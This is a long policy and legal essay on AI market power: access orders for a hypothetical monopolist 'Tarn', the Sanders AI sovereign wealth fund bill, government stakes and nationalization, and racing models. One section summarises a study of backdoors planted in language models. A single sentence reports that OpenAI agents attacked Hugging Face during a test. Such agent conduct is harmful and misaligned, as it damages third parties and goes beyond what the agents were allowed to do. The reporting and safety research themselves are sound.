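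The department is also looking at Nvidia's wider conduct. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. If Nvidia has already used scarce chips to push other products, an authority has more reason to doubt its promises about Hugging Face. Nvidia obtained the Groq technology through a licensing and hiring deal worth about $20 billion instead of buying the company outright. A merger statute should cover such deals, or companies will structure acquisitions to avoid review.

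European rules also have a gap, because they mostly apply to companies with large sales, and an important AI company may have small ones. Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai didn't automatically fall under EU rules, PYMNTS reported, but the Commission reviewed it after Italy referred it, and later approved it. As of December 4, 2026, Nvidia still expected to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, but needed regulators' approval (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026)).

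### How to draft an access order

Suppose a court finds that Tarn has a monopoly in drug-design models and used it to exclude companies that build laboratory software. The court wants to order Tarn to give those companies access.

The order should require Tarn to share only what is needed to restore competition. The software companies need answers from the model, so API access is enough and Tarn can keep its weights. The order should require the same version, speed and reliability that Tarn gives its own laboratory product. Otherwise Tarn could comply by offering an older model.

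The court could limit access to companies that make laboratory software or credibly plan to, and it could appoint someone other than Tarn to decide who qualifies. The court also has to specify in its order whether a customer may train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. If Tarn's offense was excluding software companies, it shouldn't have to help them copy the model, but a ban on distillation would be harder to defend if Tarn had excluded other model developers.

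The court would also have to decide what others pay Tarn for access. Each answer costs Tarn 0.4 cents to produce, but charging only that would recover none of the $1 billion it spent on training. If the model will produce a trillion answers over its life, training adds 0.1 cents to each. If only half of such projects succeed, investors need about twice that to make up for the failures, so a fair price would be 0.6 cents before any ordinary profit. The court could instead tell Tarn to charge others whatever it charges its own laboratory business, but Tarn could set that price at 5 cents and simply move money between its own accounts. The order would have to prevent this, for example by requiring a check that Tarn's own product would still make a profit at that price.

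A legislature that required access without any finding of wrongdoing would have to be more careful about price, because setting it at zero would risk a takings claim. US courts have long let governments set the rates of railroads and utilities, provided the owner can earn a reasonable return.

To protect the model, Tarn's safeguards should stay on, and the company should be able to check customers' identities. It also needs the right to suspend an account immediately if it sees signs of an attack or bulk copying. Since Tarn could abuse that right, an independent technical expert should review any suspension within, say, three days.

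The order should also have an end date. Judge Mehta chose six years for Google, but the market for AI models can change completely in two. The court might therefore review Tarn's order every year and end it once customers have good alternatives.

### Small analog models

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Martian propose requiring every laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent of the larger model's parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The laboratory would train it on the same data, distill it from the larger model, and release its weights under an open license. Outsiders could study the analog and develop safety methods, which the laboratory would then apply to the full model.

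The proposal depends on whether such methods transfer. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, in models of different sizes. They found an internal change that suppressed the behavior in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then adapted it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. In these larger models, the trigger went from working nearly every time to working less than 5 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but a frontier model may be hundreds of times larger and have abilities that its analog lacks. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behavior may appear only at full scale.

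It estimates the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, mostly for computing time. An analog of that size would be about right for a frontier model with a trillion parameters, since it would be 0.8 percent as large. An analog at the 5 percent limit would have 50 billion parameters and cost several times more, which Tarn could still easily afford.

Tarn would care more about what the analog reveals. Publishing it would end trade secret protection for the small model's weights, and rivals could use them to learn something about Tarn's data and methods. The paper cites Meta as evidence that a laboratory wouldn't lose customers by publishing an analog, because Meta released its Llama models openly and reported no measurable loss of API revenue. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its experience is a poor guide for a company that depends on selling access.

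Publishing weights also creates a safety problem, because nobody can withdraw them afterward and a model distilled from a dangerous one may be dangerous in some of the same ways. The proposal calls for a security evaluation before release but doesn't say what happens if the analog fails. A statute should let the laboratory withhold a failed analog and give approved researchers supervised access to it. The proposal would also enforce the duty in the United States through the Export Control Reform Act, which is a strange choice because it's hard to find a power in an export law to make a company publish technology to the whole world.

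The analog would do little for competition because its designers deliberately made it too weak to replace the product it comes from. A startup could build a cheap specialized tool on it, but a startup that needed frontier performance would still have to buy from Tarn or another large developer.

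## Taking public stakes in AI companies or nationalizing them

A government can also limit private control of AI by becoming an owner. The second Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies by early December 2026, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion, mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. Trump has also considered a stake in Nvidia. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company.

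### Income, a veto or control

Ownership can give a state income, a veto over certain decisions, or operational control, which means the power to run the company.

| Form of ownership | Income | Veto | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | A share of dividends and of any rise in value | None | None |
| Golden share | None | Over the decisions it names | None |
| Half of all voting shares | Half | Over anything that needs a majority | Shared with the other owners |
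| Nationalization | All of it, and all the losses | Complete | Complete |

If Tarn paid $1 billion in dividends, a 10 percent non-voting stake would bring the public $100 million, but it wouldn't let the government stop Tarn from publishing its weights. A golden share, which gives a government a veto over named company decisions, could let it block publication but would bring in no money. Neither share would let officials decide what Tarn trains next. That would require operational control, and the surest way to get it is nationalization, the transfer of a company or its assets into state ownership.

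A stake bought for income can also lose money. In the financial crisis that began in 2008, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60 percent of the company and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares, according to Fortune (2025). The investment may still have been right, since the government's main aim was to keep the carmaker from collapsing.

### Who the Sanders bill covers

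U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would apply to any corporation or partnership whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. The bill defines an AI business as one engaged in activities "related to" data centers, computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

Tarn, its cloud company and Nvidia would easily qualify. The definition also covers companies that few people would call AI giants. A maker of warehouse robots could qualify without having trained a frontier model, and so might a firm that installs cooling systems in data centers.

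A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, so that the public got half of the AI business only. The separated company could not be "held by" any entity engaged in another business. The bill needs to define "held", because Sanders presumably meant parent companies, but the phrase could also cover the investment funds that own 45 percent of Tarn, since they invest in other industries. If it did, those funds would have to sell their shares within the same 90 days, while the funds that own shares in every other AI company were selling too.

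### One half or one third

Companies can pay the levy only in newly issued shares. The sponsor's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the levy as 50 percent of all outstanding equity interests. Suppose Tarn has 100 million shares. On one reading of the summary, Tarn would issue 50 million more and give them to the Treasury, which would then own 50 million of 150 million shares, or one third of the company.

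The bill itself rules that reading out. It sets the tax at whatever amount leaves the Treasury with 50 percent of all shares immediately after payment. The number of new shares therefore has to satisfy

new shares ÷ (old shares + new shares) = 1/2,

which means that Tarn must issue as many new shares as it already has. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* reaches the same result with a company that has 100 shares and has to create another 100.

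| | Under the bill | If Tarn issued only half as many |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 100 million | 50 million |
| Public | 50 percent | 33.3 percent |
| Founders | 20 percent | 26.7 percent |
| Cloud company | 7.5 percent | 10 percent |
| Investment funds | 22.5 percent | 30 percent |
| Value of the public's stake | $25 billion | $16.7 billion |

The values hold if Tarn is still worth $50 billion afterward. Tarn receives nothing for the new shares, so each old share falls from $500 to $250.

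The tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Say Tarn later raises $5 billion from investors, which makes the company worth $55 billion. It would have to sell about 22 million shares at $225 each and give the Treasury the same number for free. The earlier private shareholders' stake would fall from $25 billion to $22.5 billion, and the public's would rise from $25 billion to $27.5 billion, so in effect half of the new money would go to the public. The same rule would apply to shares that Tarn gives its employees as pay, so both raising money and hiring researchers would become more expensive.

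### Who would vote the shares

The bill would create an Independent Commission for Democratic AI to vote the public's shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the Supreme Court has weakened protections of that kind since 2020, so the commission might be less independent than its name suggests.

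Half of the votes can block a proposal but can't pass one if every other shareholder votes against it. In practice, some shareholders don't vote. If Tarn's private owners cast 90 percent of their votes, the Commission would have 50 of every 95 votes cast, or about 53 percent. Founders who hold special shares with extra votes couldn't use them to outvote the Commission, because the Treasury would get an equal number of those shares. If a company underpaid the levy, the penalty would raise the public's holding to 60 percent.

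The Commission would also appoint as many directors to each board as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so cost the company money, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. A public director could vote to delay a dangerous model without having to show that the delay would be good for business, or vote to keep open a data center that loses money, and the founders would have no remedy in either case.

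American Action Forum objects that one owner would hold half of every competitor. If Tarn cut its prices and took $100 million of profit from a rival, the public fund would gain $50 million on its stake in Tarn and lose $50 million on its stake in the rival. US antitrust law generally bars anyone from being a director of two competing companies, for much the same reason. The bill would prohibit the Commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but directors who all pursue the same five goals may behave alike without coordinating.

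### The $7 trillion estimate

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, a figure that is not in the bill. Since the fund would own half of each company, the estimate implies that the covered businesses were worth about $14 trillion in June 2026. The office also promises an annual payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people.

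The arithmetic is right, but the source of the cash is less clear. The bill would authorize Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's market value each year but would prohibit any payment that required the fund to sell shares. Most of the money would therefore have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. A developer that spends all its income on its next model pays no dividends, even if its shares are valuable.

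The valuation could also prove too high. Technology shares fell sharply in the second half of 2026, and investors would presumably pay less for companies that had to hand over half of any new money they raised. If the covered businesses lost 30 percent of their value, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and the annual payment would be about $720. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but as half owner it would bear half of any later fall in the companies' value.

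Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump could veto it.

### Whether the levy is a tax or a taking

Congress has very broad power to tax, and the Supreme Court doesn't treat ordinary taxes as takings, even heavy ones. Supporters can point out that the levy would be part of the tax code, apply to every company above a threshold, and raise money for the public. They can add that no shareholder would have to hand over any shares.

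Defenders of Sanders's levy would also need to show that it is an excise on an activity rather than a "direct" tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes, such as a tax on land, among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. Excises are exempt from that rule. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, although Congress measured it by their income. Sanders labels his levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity". But a company with $201 million in AI revenue would lose half its shares, the same fraction as one with $20 billion, which makes the levy look more like a tax on owning a company than on an activity.

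Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that a seizure of property is still a taking if the government calls it a tax. Otherwise, the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in rights to use the land. He cites *Loretto*, the cable-box case, to show that taking only part of a property is still a taking. *Horne*, the raisin case, also supports his argument, because the government there demanded part of the crop instead of money.

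Sanders compares his fund to Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from the state's oil. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute responds that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). One reply is that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, but this moral claim doesn't give the government legal title to Tarn's shares.

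Somin's argument about this bill is the stronger one. Sanders released the bill's text after Somin wrote, and the text strengthens the case that control is one of the bill's aims. An ordinary tax takes a company's money without interfering in its decisions, but this one would put public directors on the company's board. If a court agreed that the levy was a taking, the government would owe shareholders the value of what it had taken, and the fund would start with debts as large as its assets.

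Congress could reduce the risk by setting a cash tax that companies could afford and letting them pay in non-voting shares if they preferred. A tax of 3 percent of Tarn's value would raise $1.5 billion, far less than Sanders wants, and it would give the public no say in what Tarn does.

Calling the levy a tax would make it harder for Tarn to block, because a federal statute generally bars lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax. Tarn might have to issue the shares first and then sue to get them back.

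### Intel, U.S. Steel and OpenAI

The Trump administration has obtained its stakes by agreement, the largest of them in Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government released $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, and Intel gave it 433.3 million shares, about 10 percent of the company. The shares were worth $27.1 billion on December 1, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), which is very critical of the deal. Their value had peaked at $61.7 billion in June.

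On paper, the government's stake in Intel provides income but very little power. It came without a board seat, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and the government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier spoken of non-voting shares, which would have restricted the government more firmly, since the parties to a voting promise can agree to change it.

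Even a passive owner can have influence if it also regulates the company. While preparing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Lutnick, who approved of the idea (Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026)). Any chief executive might call the largest shareholder before such a sale, but the government, unlike most shareholders, can also grant export licenses.

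In 2025, the U.S. government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the steelmaker. The share gives the government a veto rather than income. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, it reportedly gives the government a permanent say in whether the company moves its headquarters abroad, cuts planned investments or relocates jobs. The government obtained the share under the statute on reviewing foreign purchases of American companies, which lets officials negotiate conditions to reduce a national security risk.

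A golden share in Tarn could require the government's consent before Tarn published its weights, moved them abroad or sold itself to a foreign buyer. The foreign-purchase statute would help the government get such a share only if a foreign company were trying to buy Tarn. The share's terms should list the decisions it covers and give officials a deadline for objecting, or Tarn might have to ask permission for everything.

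In practice, European law requires governments to define and limit the powers their golden shares give them. EU governments kept golden shares in many companies they privatized, and the European Court of Justice has struck down several because they discouraged investors from other member states. In 2002 it rejected France's power to approve large shareholdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because France had set no clear criteria for refusing. It upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because Belgium could only oppose specific decisions about strategic assets after the companies had made them, had to act within strict time limits, and could be taken to court.

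OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government 5 percent of its shares. The company raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which would make the stake worth $62.5 billion. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, it would have been worth $42.6 billion. If a public fund could pay out 5 percent of the stake's November value each year, each American would get about $9. The offer is much smaller than what the Sanders bill calls for, and without special voting rights it would not change who controls OpenAI.

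Trump told reporters in November that he had thought about a stake in Nvidia but worried that someone might accuse the government of insider trading. White House officials later said people should take the idea seriously, although he had not raised it with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia doesn't need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). His objection also raises a legal question about what Nvidia would get in return. Intel got cash it badly needed, so a stake could at least pass for payment. If Nvidia got only permission to export its chips, the stake would look more like the price of a license. Trump also owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage them independently, but a government purchase could still raise their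 price.

### When consent prevents a lawsuit

A company that freely gives the government shares has not suffered a taking. It is also unlikely to sue a shareholder it has just accepted, which, according to Lawfare, is why the administration's deals have met so little resistance in court. But the agency may have lacked the power to make the deal even though the company consented.

To justify taking a stake in Intel, the Commerce Department relies on a law that lets it enter into "other transactions" in carrying out the CHIPS Act, the 2022 program that funded the grants. The wording is broad enough to make that argument plausible. But the Senate never adopted a proposal by some of its members to require companies to give the government equity in return for grants. The deal also released Intel from many of its grant obligations, although Congress had meant the money to get factories built. A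 separate 1945 statute lets an agency acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if Congress specifically authorizes it. That restriction is more likely to matter for a majority stake than for 10 percent of Intel.

Pressure on a company can weaken the argument that it consented to a government stake. According to internal notes from August 2025, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro told Intel's finance chief on a call not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said this would have consequences he couldn't predict. Eleven days before the call, Trump had publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. The board found the financial terms unattractive, then approved the deal two days later.

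Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is challenging the deal in a derivative suit, in which a shareholder brings a claim that belongs to the company. The *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed in March, names the board, Lutnick and the Commerce Department. Paisner alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel replies that it negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Stan reports that a judge will hear the case on December 10.

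The litigation over the rescue of the insurer AIG shows why it matters whether a shareholder sues for himself or on the company's behalf. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion and demanded 79.9 percent of the company. Starr, a large AIG shareholder, sued for compensation. In 2015 a trial judge found that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the shares, but awarded Starr nothing because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. Two years later the Federal Circuit threw out the ruling on the shares because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. Paisner's suit avoids part of that problem by asserting Intel's own claims, but he still has to persuade a court to let him do so over the board's objection.

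The AIG case also suggests how a court might distinguish hard bargaining from coercion. A government that offers new money in return for shares is offering something the company had no right to. Threatening to withhold something the company has already earned, or to investigate it without cause, is much harder to defend. Intel's case falls between the two because the company had won its grants but was behind schedule on its factories and may have been at risk of losing the grants anyway.

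If the Commerce Department told Tarn that it could have an export license only by giving the government 10 percent of its shares, Tarn would have a good argument under *Dolan*, the bicycle-path case, because a stake doesn't make an export any safer. It would have that argument even if it had agreed to the deal. Tarn might not dare to make it while the same officials were deciding its other applications. But a company generally has six years to bring a compensation claim against the United States, so Tarn might still sue later, under a new board or a new administration.

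### Seizing a laboratory

If a company refuses to sell or give up control, the president can't simply take it over. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had decided against giving presidents such a power.

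The mills stayed open under their own managers while the case was pending, so Truman had taken much less operational control than "seizure" suggests, but he still lost. The safest reading of *Youngstown* is that nationalization needs an act of Congress. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition some property, but that power lapsed in 1953. A president who wanted to seize Tarn could still argue that Congress has never rejected a power to take over AI laboratories, and that the emergency is greater than a steel strike.

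Even if Congress grants the power, the government still has to pay. *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) shows what it can owe for temporary control. In 1943 the government took over a mine for about five months to stop a strike, and ordered extra benefits for the miners. The company kept running the mine under government orders, but the Supreme Court held that this was still a taking and made the government pay $2,241 for losses the extra benefits had caused. So if officials ran Tarn and raised its engineers' pay to stop them from quitting, the government might have to cover the extra cost.

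*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) concerned an Omaha laundry that the Army used for more than three years. The company had no other plant and had to abandon its customers. When the government permanently takes a building, it normally pays only for the building, because the owner can move the business elsewhere. But because this taking was temporary, Kimball couldn't reasonably buy a second plant, and the Supreme Court held that the government also had to pay for any lasting loss in the value of the company's customer relationships.

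### What six months of control would cost

Suppose Congress authorizes the government to take over Tarn's operations for 182 days, and chips like Tarn's rent for $2 an hour. Tarn uses 100,000 of them, so the rent is

100,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours × 182 days = $873.6 million,

or about $874 million. Tarn would not receive most of this, because it owns only 20,000 of the chips. Its share would be about $175 million, and the cloud company would get the other $699 million.

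The rent doesn't cover most of what the government would be using. Tarn's model is worth $5 billion and will be out of date in a year, so half a year of exclusive use might cost another $2.5 billion. Under *Kimball*, Tarn could also claim for customers it permanently lost. If losing them lowered the price a buyer would pay for the company by 5 percent, that loss would also be $2.5 billion. Some of it may already be included in the model's value, and a court would have to avoid counting it twice. Even so, the government could easily owe several times the rent.

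For a permanent takeover, the US government would owe the market price, which is $50 billion for Tarn or about $1.25 trillion for OpenAI. It couldn't lower that price by threatening a company and then paying its reduced value, since courts normally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned purchase. A genuine safety law passed earlier could lower the price, because nobody would pay $5 billion for Tarn's model if Tarn couldn't legally sell it.

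European governments have more freedom to pay owners less than market value when they nationalize a company. Britain nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 and used a formula that many of the owners thought paid them far too little. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the payments because a state carrying out a large economic reform may have good reasons to pay less than full market value. In 2012 it rejected a complaint by shareholders in Northern Rock, a failed British bank, who had received nothing because the valuation left out the public support that had kept the bank open. Shareholders in a financially healthy AI developer would have a much stronger claim, but shareholders in one that depended on government loans might not.

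### The Atomic Energy Act

The United States has nationalized a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The Act barred anyone else from owning this material and provided compensation for those who already did.

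Private companies still did much of the work. Firms such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran government plants under contract. A 1954 law let companies build their own reactors, but they had to lease the fuel from the government. Private ownership of fissile material became legal only in 1964.

Congress could use a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government owns the weights of any model above a danger threshold and leases them back to the developer for approved uses. But in 1946 Congress took very little, because the government had paid for the bomb project and already owned nearly all the material. Private investors paid for today's frontier models and chips, so the same law would now create enormous compensation claims. Fissile material is also scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy, whereas a thief who downloaded Tarn's weights would have an identical copy that the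 government didn't own.

AI chips are physical, hard to make, and necessary for training. A government that owned the largest chip clusters and leased them out could decide who trained which models, but it would first have to buy the clusters.

### Soft nationalization

Some researchers expect the US government to take control of AI laboratories without buying or seizing them, which they call "soft nationalization". The government would combine contracts, security clearances, export rules, reviews before release and perhaps a small stake, until laboratories needed officials' approval for most important decisions. This would give the government much of the control it wanted, avoid most of the cost, and keep managers and staff in place.

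The government already has some of the control over AI companies that ownership would give it. The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline with a letter, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, and the White House helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive in November after the board had removed him. The government didn't need to own shares in any of these companies to do this. But the Pentagon failed to make Anthropic change its contract terms, and Anthropic won one of the two lawsuits that followed, so control that depends on a company's fear of the government can fail when the company decides to fight.

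Soft nationalization is convenient because it can bypass Congress, which is also the main objection to it. To pass a nationalization law, Congress has to debate it and compensate the owner for what the government takes. When officials instead pressure a company through phone calls and license decisions, Congress may never vote, the owner may never get paid, and outsiders may not learn what the company gave up. A government that intends to direct a laboratory should at least put the arrangement in a published agreement with an end date.

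Its supporters have a strong practical argument, though, that seizing a laboratory outright could destroy what makes it valuable. Tarn is worth $50 billion, but its current model accounts for $5 billion of that and its own chips, at $30,000 each, for $600 million. Most of the rest comes from models that investors expect Tarn's researchers to build. The government can take the building and the weights, but the Constitution forbids it to force the researchers to work. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was reinstated within days.

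Researchers might stay if they believed in the government's purpose, as many physicists did during the Second World War, or if it paid them as much as they earn now. Their leaving would matter less to a government that only wanted to stop a dangerous project, but it would still have to consider where they went, because they could take their knowledge to a rival laboratory in another country.

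## Choosing between access rules, antitrust measures and ownership limits

A regulator may want Tarn to have a safer model and less market power. A measure that helps with one aim often makes the other harder to achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that breakups, data-sharing rules and other familiar antitrust remedies may have unintended consequences when the technology also matters for defense.

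### How wider access can spread danger

Suppose that anyone who holds a frontier model's weights has a 2 percent chance each year of losing them to a thief, and that the thefts are independent of each other. The figure is invented. With n holders, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − 0.98^n.

The annual chance is 2 percent if only Tarn holds the weights, about 9.6 percent with five holders and 18.3 percent with ten. Over five years, it rises to 9.6 percent with one holder and about 64 percent with ten.

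Thefts may not be independent. If all ten holders rely on the same security software, a thief who finds a flaw in it could rob several at once. That would make the chance of at least one theft lower than 18.3 percent, but a single theft might do as much harm as several, since the thief can copy the file as often as they like. Holders also differ in how careful they are. If Tarn shares its weights with one startup that has a 10 percent yearly chance of theft, the combined chance is 11.8 percent, higher than with five careful holders. An order that makes a developer share weights should therefore set security standards for the recipients as well as limit their number.

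If rivals use the model through a monitored interface instead, Tarn remains the only holder, and the chance that the weights are stolen stays at 2 percent however many customers it has. Criminals may still hijack a customer's account. With ten customers and a 2 percent chance for each, the chance of at least one hijacking is again 18.3 percent. But Tarn can close a hijacked account within minutes, while nobody can recall stolen weights. Distillation also remains possible. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) notes that the White House has accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Rivals also expose their queries to Tarn and lose access to the model whenever Tarn has an outage.

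### Whether more rivals means less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes a well-known argument that competition erodes caution. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so choosing full safety lowers its score by 1. The team with the highest score wins and avoids disaster with probability equal to its own s.

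If a team wins without causing a disaster, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds someone else winning. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains that μ represents how hard the AI is to develop relative to how hard it is to make fully safe.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, Tarn leads the runner-up by 0.3, and enmity is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster. If Tarn chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. It would then have nearly a 20 percent chance of a good outcome instead of no chance, so it would take the risk. Tarn can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.3, because the runner-up would then need a level below zero to win. In general, the leader's safety level equals its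 lead divided by the enmity level, up to a maximum of 1.

Extra teams tend to make the race closer, which shrinks the lead and therefore the leader's safety. With μ = 4 and e = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know everyone's capability | Teams know nobody's capability, including their own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 percent | 0 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent | 20 percent |
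| 10 | 65 percent | 60 percent |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. Reducing enmity (e) to 0.5 lowers the risk with five informed teams from 45 to 27 percent. A windfall clause, a company's advance promise to share any enormous profit, could reduce enmity by making it less bad to come second. A shareholder with stakes in several developers could also reduce it, although a competition authority would object for the same reasons it objects to common ownership in other industries.

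The model assumes that one team wins everything, that safety work only slows a team down, and that each team chooses its safety level once. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Later models relax some of these assumptions and reach different conclusions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback that destroys its own gains, so it has a selfish reason to be careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt all the players equally. The size of that harm doesn't affect each player's choice between deploying now and waiting, so they race however large it is. This holds only if each player thinks its own restraint wouldn't make the catastrophe less likely.

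*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two more results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share the risk of a disaster, and find that the firms keep racing if the risk is low but can't race forever if it is high. In their model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, which seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*. The difference is that firms trying to keep a slower pace need to know whether the others are cheating. An inspector could confirm that Tarn had kept its promises without telling rivals how far ahead Tarn was.

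Others doubt that racing is rational at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases the risks to the racer and makes its opponents more likely to race too.

Defenders of competition mainly reply that rivals find each other's mistakes and keep everyone from depending on one system. Suppose each developer's model has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If every hospital uses Tarn's model, the chance that all of them are exposed is 10 percent. If hospitals use five independently built models, the chance that all five are flawed is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 41 percent. Competition therefore helps most when the worst outcome is every system failing together, and much less when one escaped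 or stolen model can do the worst damage by itself.

Competition can also reward caution. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that customers won't buy dangerous products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that developers also compete for staff, and that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. But customers and recruits can only reward practices they can see, and many of the people at risk are neither customers nor recruits.

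Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether competition makes companies more careful. Victor Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that New York garages with more local competitors were more lenient in vehicle emissions tests. Drivers want to pass, but other people breathe the fumes. Similarly, a customer may want an AI model with few safeguards while a hospital bears the risk. No AI laboratory paused after an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month halt. However, OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. One company's response to a public embarrassment doesn't show that competition makes laboratories careful, but it does show that a laboratory can sometimes pause despite competition.

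### When competitors agree to slow down

If racing between developers is the problem, the obvious remedy is for them to agree to slow down together, but such an agreement would invite antitrust scrutiny.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements among competitors to limit output, per se, without considering the justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that a coordinated pause looks like such an agreement on its face, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

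The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and others should stop work on similar models until someone fixes the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still lets one company's failure stop another's product. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. As Felstead points out, a plaintiff would use the same commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work to prove an illegal agreement.

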